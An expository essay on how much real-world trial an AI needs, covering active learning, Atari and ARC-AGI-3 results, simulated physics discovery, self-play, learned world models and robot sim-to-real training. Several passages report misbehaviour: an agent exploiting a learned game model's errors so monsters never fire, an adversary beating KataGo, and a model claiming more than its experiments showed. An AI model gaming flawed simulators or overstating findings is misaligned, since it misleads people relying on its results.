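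Learning something can also take fewer questions than confirming it. If the band is one degree wide, an AI that assumes the machine never stalls is right at 99% of temperatures without asking anything. To be sure there is no wider band, it would need to check about 100 temperatures. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a proof that choosing questions eventually helps in a very broad class of problems, provided the learner doesn't have to know when it has succeeded. Operators about to approve a drug do have to know whether it has. The proof also assumes that every answer is correct. One wrong reading can send the halving method to the wrong side of the threshold, and for some kinds of noise, choosing questions reduces the number needed by only a constant factor.

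### Kittens in a carousel

A well-known experiment suggests that animals need to act in order to learn to see properly. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from daily three-hour sessions in a lit carousel. One kitten of each pair walked around, and its movements carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but the carried kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

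One explanation was that being carried had made the kittens generally reluctant to respond to what they saw. In a 1970 study, Hein, Held and a colleague covered one eye while a kitten walked and the other while it was carried. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, which counts against that explanation.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens had simply paid less attention. In their experiment, kittens that couldn't walk around still learned to judge depth if they watched toy cars racing on a track, but not if they had similar exposure to light and nothing interesting to look at. So walking may have helped mainly because it made the kittens look where they were going. The original experiment was also about how a young animal's vision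 develops, so it is weak evidence about whether a machine can learn what a drug does.

Samiei and colleagues tested this more directly with adults, who had to identify which objects made a machine respond. Some chose their own tests, some watched a recording of someone else's tests, and a third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of the third group.

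The watchers saw the same tests and results, so an ideal reasoner would have done as well by watching. People probably learn more from their own tests because they pay closer attention and can test the idea they have in mind. A machine that keeps track of every result and considers every hypothesis might learn as much from watching the same tests. Choosing its own tests would still help, since someone else's may not address whatever it is still unsure about.

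### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A learner may even be able to learn to experiment by watching. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) built simulated systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as high as possible. The researchers trained a network only to predict the expert's actions, so it never tried anything itself during training.

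In all the training examples, D had no effect on E. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where E depended mainly on D, with the goal of raising E. It ran experiments, found the new link and scored close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered each time, it learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

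Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model that had learned only from text. They gave it four written examples of experiments that tested which feature of an object mattered, such as its colour or shape. The model could then find the right feature in a new case, even if that feature had never mattered in the examples. It could do this only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

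These systems were tiny, and the network had a nearly perfect expert to copy. It had learned from records how to discover the links in a new system, but it still had to act to do so, because watching wasn't enough to reveal them. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also learn from their own actions to be more reliable than systems that only watch.

Pearl has argued that a system trained only to fit observed data stays at the level of association, whatever it optimises. Lampinen and colleagues answer that data from an experiment are still experimental data when someone else reads about them. If a technician reports that she loosened 20 belts by hand and 16 of the machines vibrated, a reader who trusts the report should change the odds by the same factor of 47 as she does. Language models are trained on a vast number of such reports. Silver and Sutton are right that someone has to test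 ideas against the world, but nothing in the belt example requires that to be the AI.

The reader does have to know how the data came about. "The belt was loose and the machine vibrated" could mean that the technician loosened the belt or that she found it loose, and only the first is evidence about which causes which. The reader also has to know what she left out. Suppose loose belts have no effect, so that 10 of the 20 machines vibrate, and she writes up only those 10. A reader who doesn't know about the others would multiply the odds by 1.6^10, or about 110, in favour of the wrong answer. An AI could avoid this mistake by running the trials itself or by asking in advance for all the results.

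No such reports exist yet for the new drug. The sealed AI can learn from older trials how to test a drug, and can decide which dose to try first and what to measure. A technician then has to add the drug to real liver cells and send back the results.

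## How many tries do current systems need in an unfamiliar world?

How often the technician has to go back to the liver cells depends on how much the AI learns from each result. Researchers usually measure this in video games and simulated worlds, where a program can count every action and restart as often as needed. In about ten years, the best AI systems have gone from needing hundreds of times as much practice as a person to needing fewer actions than a person. However, the early and late systems played different games and started with very different amounts of knowledge.

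### From 38 days of Atari to two hours

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program called DQN that learned 49 Atari video games by trial and error, starting each game with an untrained network. It received only the screen and the score. For each game it made 50 million decisions, each lasting four frames. An Atari shows 60 frames a second, so DQN played for

50,000,000 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3 million seconds

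or about 38 days without a break. The professional tester whose scores DeepMind used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours. DQN got more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored nothing. A player of that game has to get down several ladders and past a skull before earning any points, which makes it much like the lock that needs 20 correct presses.

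In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which made only 100,000 decisions per game, or just under two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score on a standard set of 26 Atari games was 109%. DQN had needed 500 times as much play to do about as well. (The 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge.)

EfficientZero needed less experience than DQN mainly because it learned a model of the game and reused its data more. DQN learned only which actions tended to raise the score. EfficientZero also learned to predict what would happen after each action, and it used this model to look ahead about 50 times before every real move. DQN trained on each stored moment about eight times on average, and EfficientZero around 300 times. As its model improved, EfficientZero also recalculated what it should have done at earlier moments. The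 score stays the same on most moves, so Ye and colleagues also trained the model to predict a compressed version of the next screen, which gave it something to learn from every frame.

A learned model isn't essential. In 2023 an agent called BBF did about as well on the same 26 games without looking ahead. It used a much larger network and periodically reset part of it so that early experience didn't dominate. Learned models have worked outside games too. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues used one to teach a four-legged robot to get up off its back and walk in about an hour, without a simulator.

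All these agents started from scratch, whereas people already know what a ladder is. Today's fastest learners are language models, which bring a lot of knowledge to a new game. The best record of their progress comes from a test whose designers tried to make most of that knowledge useless.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 short games in which nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on what Spelke calls core knowledge, such as knowledge of objects, simple geometry and things that pursue goals. An easy first level introduces each game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers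 rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It used their results to set a human baseline for each level, and it scores an AI by

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In practice, official runs stop an AI once it has used five times the human number, when finishing the level would earn only 4% anyway. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

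The score counts only actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before it presses a key. A high score is therefore evidence that the model can replace some trying with thinking, at least in worlds this small. It still has to try something, because thinking about the first frame cannot reveal what an unlabelled key does.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, although it could finish commercial video games and had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time.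 Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also began dropping the oldest moves.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the discarded history with summaries. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapted setup. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz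 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapted setup, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%.

The adapted setup let the models remember their own thinking but gave them no hints about the games and no extra actions. Human players could remember their thinking all along, so the adapted scores seem the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize still believes that a future general AI should manage with its own notes.

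Extra reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra much more with the standard setup than with the adapted one. With the standard setup, its score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", and 98.6% at the maximum. This is probably because, with the standard setup, much of its reasoning went into recovering what it had already worked out.

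With the adapted setup and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI might finish these games but would need far more exploration than a person. Running the model on the 55 private games at those settings cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

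Weaker models could do much better when a program organised their guesses and tests. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write a game's rules as a program, check it against every observation so far, and use it to plan. In July a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games this way, without any change to the models. This score is somewhat inflated, because the team used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

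Similar methods now work on a single graphics card. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests its guesses with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.6 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, using an open model and no internet connection. The system never adjusts the model's connections on the test games, so whatever it learns about them is in its notes and current input. Tufa Labs won the final ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

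### Seeing the grid

A model often receives each frame as thousands of numbers, one for each cell. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that this format causes most of the wasted actions. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of a maze-like game in four forms. With only the numbers, it spent 200 to 300 actions, repeatedly hitting walls it hadn't recognised, and never finished. With a picture it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a description of the layout as well it needed 12. When it could also write programs to search for a route, it finished in six, compared with about ten for a person. This was one trial of one model on one level, so the exact numbers mean little, but the first result was far worse than the others.

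Banwait then wrote a program that describes each frame to the model. Some of its statements are about geometry, such as which places can be reached or which two shapes match after a rotation. Others are guesses about what things are for, each with an action that would test it. For example, one guess might be that a certain square is the player's piece, with the suggestion to press an arrow key and see whether it moves. On 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop the program, the geometric statements were always right, but the guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the kind of guess. So a learner with better perception can avoid bumping into walls, but it still has to press a key to find out which piece it controls.

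The ARC Prize Foundation had reached the opposite conclusion about perception. On one game, a hand-built strategy raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% without changing the format of the frames, so the model must have been able to read them well enough. On another game, the same strategy left it at 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also tripled while it was still reading frames as text. Banwait's system scored 16.5 in the competition, far below Frieder's system, which used the same open model. Frieder credits a combination of many design choices rather than any single one. Perception is probably a serious obstacle for some models on some games, but Banwait's claim that it governs performance on the whole test is too strong.

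### Laws that no textbook contains

Scientists often have to infer things that nobody can see. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this in 22 simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours, so that a model can't simply recall the answer. In one world, a force regularly switches between attraction and repulsion. Others have invisible particles that pull on the visible ones, several kinds of particle that interact differently, or extra dimensions of space.

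In each round, the model chooses where to place test particles, their starting speeds and charges, and when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions with about 5% random error. The model can also propose a law and have a program find the constants that best fit the data. When the rounds run out, it submits its law as a program and explains it in words.

To pass, it must meet two criteria. The law must predict the paths of new particles with

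mean squared error ÷ variance of the particles' positions < 0.1

and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model grades the explanation against a list of points that experts wrote for that world. The second criterion is there because a formula can fit the paths well and still miss what produces them, as when a model fitted ellipses to planets without finding gravity.

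Wiemann and colleagues gave eleven models five attempts at each of 22 worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 11 worlds at least once, and GPT-5.5 passed eight. On a single attempt, Opus 4.7 passed about 26% of worlds and GPT-5.5 about 22%. No other model passed more than two worlds in five attempts, and four passed none.

Even the two leaders usually failed where something was hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. Wiemann and colleagues mainly blame too little experimentation. In one example, the model took measurements at too few different times to show that the force was changing. Hidden causes are especially easy to miss because a more complicated law for the visible particles may fit the same measurements. The model then has to look for evidence against a law that already fits its data.

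The two leaders used their experiments differently. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, but its pass rate stopped improving after four rounds while its predictions kept getting better. Claude Opus 4.7 started more slowly and was still improving at 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants. Extra tries help little if a learner only uses them to measure the constants of a wrong law more precisely.

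To find out how much the choice of experiment mattered, they also ran a version in which the simulator placed the test particles at random. Both leading models did worse, and Claude Opus 4.7's performance dropped more, so part of their success came from choosing good experiments. For the open models, choosing their own experiments made little difference. That fits the theory of active learning, in which choosing reduces the number of tries only if the learner picks cases where its remaining hypotheses make different predictions.

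Better models may well have closed much of this gap since these scores were recorded. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the original setup, and its successors have nearly solved that test. Failures that come from stopping too early also look easier to train away than failures of mathematics.

### Formulas, prior knowledge and the price of a measurement

NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, has 324 tasks based on altered versions of known laws, which separates working out a law from remembering one. The model is given the quantities that matter and has to find the formula that connects them. Wiemann and colleagues report that the best models of the time solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and that even slight noise halved their performance. PhysGym has 97 problems and varies how much information the model gets about each one, to measure how much of its success comes from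 prior knowledge.

In *MAD Physics*, Jain, Bennani and colleagues (2026) give an AI a fixed budget for measuring a simulated world that it can't change. The AI decides what to measure, when, and how precisely, and more precise measurements use more of the budget. It must then predict what the system will do at a later time. The simulation's altered laws include gravity that weakens in proportion to distance instead of its square.

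Suppose a cheap reading has an error of 1 millimetre and a better instrument has an error of 0.1. If the errors are random and independent, averaging n cheap readings of the same thing gives an error of

1 ÷ √n millimetres

so it takes 100 cheap readings to match one good one. If the good one costs less than 100 cheap ones, it is the better buy for pinning down a single position. But the AI could also spread the cheap readings over different times, and discover a change in the motion that one excellent reading would have missed. Jain and colleagues tested four Gemini models, of which the newest was Gemini 3 Flash, and found weaknesses in how they explored and collected data. All four are now well behind the best models.

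### When nobody says there is anything to find

In all these tests, the model is given a game to win or a system to work out. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated glass room of balls and boxes and invited them to explore, without setting either task. Of the 15 scenes, 14 broke one law of ordinary physics, and the models had up to 100 turns to push, throw and lift things or build measuring devices.

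In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls could have been exchanging colours, or each could have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red, so it could rule out flipping with one well-chosen try.

A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly, including when it applies, and the model's experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law equally often, but always claimed more than its experiments had shown. GPT-6 Astra's claims were nearly always well supported but often incomplete. In one scene, it found that two red balls attracted each other, but didn't work out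 how the force depended on distance or whether the force applied to other red balls.

Giving GPT-6 Astra more tries didn't help. When Yang, Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 500 turns, it still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved. When they told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6% and it used fewer turns. Without the ability to build devices, it made discoveries in only 4.8% of runs.

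The model that used half as many actions as people on ARC-AGI-3 often overlooked a law of nature when it had no reason to expect one, though the standard of proof was strict and stronger models have come out since. Unlike a player finishing an ARC-AGI-3 level, a scientist gets no signal that the work is done. The sealed AI's operators would be wise to tell it what kind of surprise they are worried about, and to make it keep testing after it finds an answer.

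### What the tests leave out

ARC-AGI-3 is deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one press is enough to learn what a key does in a given situation. In the factory, it took about 385 tries of each repair to reliably tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one. Thinking can help an AI decide which repairs to compare, but if it has no other information about them, it can't avoid most of those tries. An AI that needs half as many actions as a person in a deterministic game won't necessarily need half as many trials as a person to test a drug.

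DiscoverPhysics includes only random noise, which is the easiest kind to handle because the errors tend to cancel out over many measurements. If a real thermometer reads two degrees too high every time, averaging a thousand readings won't correct it. Someone has to check the thermometer against another instrument to find the error. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds have few particles and no consistent errors of this kind.

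These tests also give feedback almost immediately, and mistakes do little harm. An ARC-AGI-3 game waits while the model thinks, then shows the result of each action straight away. If every action took a day, as a test on liver cells might, a level of 50 actions would take about seven weeks. The scoring counts all actions equally, and a player who loses can restart the level. A learner could therefore earn an excellent score with a method that includes an early fatal mistake, but such a method would be unsuitable for testing a drug on patients.

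The biggest omission from these counts is what the models learned before they started. EfficientZero's 100,000 decisions were all the experience it had, whereas the count for GPT-6 Astra begins at the first frame of a new game, after the model had already been trained on a vast amount of text and with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Some of that training may have involved similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly used their colour code in its reasoning without having been told it. A company could generate millions of practice puzzles and train a model on the solutions it gets right.

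The foundation keeps most of its ARC-AGI-3 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones, so memorised answers can't explain the scores. General practice at exploring small grid worlds might explain some of the improvement, but the AI companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell. If practice does explain some of it, the models have still learned something useful, much as the factory AI did from its 2,000 earlier stalls. But that practice would help the sealed AI with its liver question only to the extent that testing a drug is like playing those games.

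## Can thinking, self-play and simulation replace contact with the world?

A company can give a model millions of practice games because the games run inside a computer, where each attempt takes a fraction of a second and mistakes do no damage. The sealed AI can also prove theorems, play against itself and build simulators inside the data centre. Whether this teaches it anything about livers depends on how much it can work out from the information it already has.

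### Learning with nothing new to observe

*Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) starts from the puzzle that people often learn something new without observing anything new, by explaining something to themselves or picturing how a row of gears would turn. Language models can do this too. In Lombrozo's example, GPT-4 was asked whether 420 is 60% of 700. It answered no, then calculated that 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrected itself without feedback.

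Her solution is that the learner already had the information, but in a form the learner couldn't use. A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, and still turn into it. Rewriting a Roman numeral in Arabic digits adds no information about the number, but makes it much easier to see whether the number is even.

Information theory has a precise version of the first half of this. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the learner's data and Z anything the learner calculates from Y alone. Then

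information about X in Z ≤ information about X in Y

In logic, a valid conclusion is true in every possible world where the premises are true, so drawing it can't rule out any of those worlds or show which one is actual.

But a mind can have information without being able to use it yet. Only one pair of primes multiplies to 8,051, yet most people would need a few minutes to find 83 and 97. Lombrozo points out that a mind with unlimited resources could work out the consequences of each observation as it arrived. Real minds lack the time and memory to do this, so they can learn a great deal by thinking about what they have already observed.

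Thinking can also expose a contradiction. Lombrozo's earlier chapter, *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, treats scientific thought experiments as the standard case. In Galileo's example, someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than either stone because it weighs more. So speed can't depend on weight in that way, and we can work this out without dropping a stone. However, the argument doesn't show that gold and wood fall alike, because a difference between materials involves no contradiction. Newton's pendulum experiments and Eötvös's measurements tested whether they do.

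### Proofs and the programs that check them

Mathematics suits this kind of learning best, because a theorem holds whatever the world is like. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on since 1999.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. A list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" mentions n variables, and the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Cleverer methods take fewer, but the hypothesis said that there is some fixed number c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, the main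 factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is at most

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c the exponent eventually drops below cn.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It therefore took an argument to show that the hypothesis was false, because nobody could have learned this by timing the algorithm on real puzzles.

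The models found that argument without any outside observations. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its version with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that there was a simpler refutation by late November.

Finding a proof can still involve a lot of trial and error. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that a certain function's important zeros, which govern the prime numbers, all lie on one line. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. It then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's arguments. Thirty of the copies tried to come up with new ideas and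 failed, and two developed the ones that worked. Claude and its copies raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but didn't prove the hypothesis.

This is very close to Campbell's variation and selective retention, but with calculation in place of the world. It is also cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten results at roughly $2,000.

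Selection only works if the learner can tell a good proof from a bad one. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof in a formal language and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or from steps it has already accepted. A false proof will therefore fail, however wild the search that produced it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after several independent checkers had accepted it.

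People had also compared the theorem with an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, since a checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own machine checks and found no error, but his 265-page draft explanation still left thirteen statements to prove.

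A proof checker like Lean is much less useful to the sealed AI's operators. The AI could prove from a list of assumptions about the liver that a new drug is harmless, and Lean would accept the proof even if half the assumptions were wrong.

### Forty-four million games of chess

A board game has exact rules too, but a player also faces an opponent. In self-play, a program generates training experience by playing against copies of itself under known rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, starting from a network with random weights.

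The network looks at a position and produces two things, a probability p for each possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. Before each move, the program follows about 1,600 lines of play from the current position, spending more of them on moves that look promising. The share of this search that goes to each move gives new probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own because the search has looked ahead. The program picks a move, and so on until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

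(z − v)² − Σ π × ln(p)

where the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full formula has another term that keeps the connections from growing too large.) If the network put v at 0.2 and the player won, the first part is 0.64, and training moves v upwards. The second part makes the network's first impression of each move more like what the search concluded. The next search then starts from better impressions and gets further.

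AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 games a second. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

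AlphaZero still relied on trial and error, and needed far more of it than any human player, but with self-play each try took very little time and computation. This was possible because the rules of the game completely determine what happens in it. The programmers supplied those rules, which Marcus counts as built-in structure, and a program that follows them gets the exact result of every move and can score every finished game.

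Even when the rules are known exactly, self-play may not explore everything that matters. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into blunders, although it wasn't good at Go in general. One of its methods was to surround a group of stones that formed a loop. Human players could learn this method and use it without a computer. KataGo had played millions of games against copies of itself, but those games had seldom included this kind of attack.

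### A model that sets its own exercises

With Go, people chose the game, but in Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a language model makes up its own programming problems. Given a program, it either predicts the output for an input or looks for an input that would produce a given output. It also writes programs from examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks each answer.

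The model needs a reason to set useful problems, because it could otherwise earn easy rewards on trivial ones. If it solves a problem on a share s of its attempts, the problem setter's reward is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0

A problem it solves on two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. Problems it always or never solves earn nothing, so the problems that earn the most are hard but possible.

This training raised a 7-billion-connection model's average score on standard programming and mathematics tests by about ten percentage points, to about 50%. The score rose more in mathematics than in programming, even though all the practice was with code. This is good evidence that skills a model learns from exercises it makes for itself can carry over to a related subject.

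The "zero" in the name means no human-written exercises. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, so these results don't show what a system could do without that earlier training.

### Practice inside a learned model

A learner may be able to learn a simulator from records even when nobody can write down the rules. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap did this for Minecraft in 2025 with Dreamer 4, the agent that learned to get diamonds from recordings alone. The recordings covered about 2,500 hours of people's play, including their key presses and mouse movements.

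Dreamer 4 first learned a world model that predicts the next frames of video from earlier frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it trained by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It started from a recorded moment and chose its own actions, the world model predicted the resulting video, and it received a reward if the task succeeded in that video.

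In hour-long tests in the real game, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It got a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 actions, in 0.7% of attempts. Practice inside the model also improved the agent more than imitation of the same recordings did. The world model learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions from only 100 hours of recordings that included key presses, and could use the rest as plain video. This finding matters more for machines outside games, where recordings of actions are scarce.

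Small errors in a learned model add up. Suppose each simulated second has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in a way that matters. Ten seconds will be right 99% of the time, but a whole hour will be right only

0.999^3600 ≈ 2.7%

of the time. Starting each stretch of practice from a recorded moment helps, because it keeps the stretches short and close to things that really happened. It can't help much with parts of the world that nobody recorded.

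An agent seeking reward also tends to find the places where the model is wrong in its favour. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is how long the player survives. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever shooting. It survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random averaged 210. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, which made such tricks unreliable, the agent's average fell to 918 in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

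Ordinary random errors in a simulator can mislead an AI in the same way. Suppose an AI uses a simulator to compare 100 plans that are all really worth 10 points, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 15 points, because the AI has picked the plan that the simulator overestimated most. Comparing more plans makes this overestimate larger, so extra thinking can make the problem worse.

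### Robots that learn in simulation

Robotics engineers usually write much of the simulator from the laws of motion. Their robots then have to cope with the simulator's errors, which are often in friction, the give in a soft material or the delay before a motor responds. A robot may learn to walk in simulation in a way that depends on the exact grip of the simulated floor, then fall over on a real one.

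The standard remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers change the simulator's settings from run to run, so the floor is slippery in one and the left leg is too heavy in the next. A controller that copes with all these versions can't rely on any single setting. If the real robot's properties are within the range it trained on, the controller can treat it as one more version. Some controllers also learn to work out within a few moments which version they are in, much as the factory AI inferred from one stall what kind of machine it had.

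The ranges have to be wide enough to include the true values. If a simulator has 20 uncertain settings, and each range has an independent 90% chance of including the true value, all 20 will do so only about 12% of the time, as with the 20 presses at the lock. But very wide ranges can make a robot too cautious. If it has to be ready for ice everywhere, it will shuffle even on dry ground. Randomisation also doesn't cover things the engineers left out of the simulator, such as a cable that catches on the robot's arm.

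The method now works very well for walking. In December 2025 Younggyo Seo and colleagues described how to train a humanoid robot's walking controller in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, with thousands of simulated robots practising at once. The controllers then worked on real robots. Handling objects is harder, but simulation training is getting better at it. In Nvidia's VIRAL project, also from late 2025, a humanoid trained entirely in simulation used an ordinary camera to see as it walked back and forth, picking things up and putting them down, for up to 54 rounds in a row. The project used up to 64 graphics cards, and training with only a few often failed.

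Even a little real-world practice can substantially improve what a robot learns in simulation. Tairan He and colleagues (2025) had a humanoid robot try athletic moves it had learned in simulation and recorded where its movements went wrong. They trained a small network to correct the simulator so that the simulated robot made the same errors, then retrained the robot in the corrected simulator. This reduced its tracking errors by up to about half.

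Other groups have had real robots do the practice. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley had robot arms learn jobs such as pushing a memory stick into a circuit board, with a person taking over when an attempt was going badly. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the arms succeeded nearly every time. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that practice and human corrections had roughly halved its robots' failures and more than doubled their output on some of its hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso.

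These results come from different robots and tasks, so they can't show exactly how much real practice helps. Still, the pattern is fairly easy to explain, because a walking robot is mostly rigid parts that follow well-understood laws, whereas nobody has a very good simulator for a crumpled shirt.

### Calculating what nobody has measured

The obvious objection is that a simulator returns only the consequences of what people built into it or it learned from data. For example, liver enzymes turn part of each dose of paracetamol into a poisonous by-product, and an overdose produces more of it than the liver can neutralise. If a simulated liver lacked that reaction, an overdose would appear harmless however many times the AI ran the simulation.

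But known laws imply an enormous number of facts that nobody has measured, and recent AI models are extremely good at working some of them out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. Without hints, GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of under $3. It got 92% without internet access, which suggests that it had already absorbed much of the literature.

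In one problem, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the AI has to find the width of the first disturbances that develop at a given height. It can do this by solving the equations of fluid motion on a computer, without a plate or any fluid. The computed width can replace a measurement, provided the equations and the stated conditions describe the real flow.

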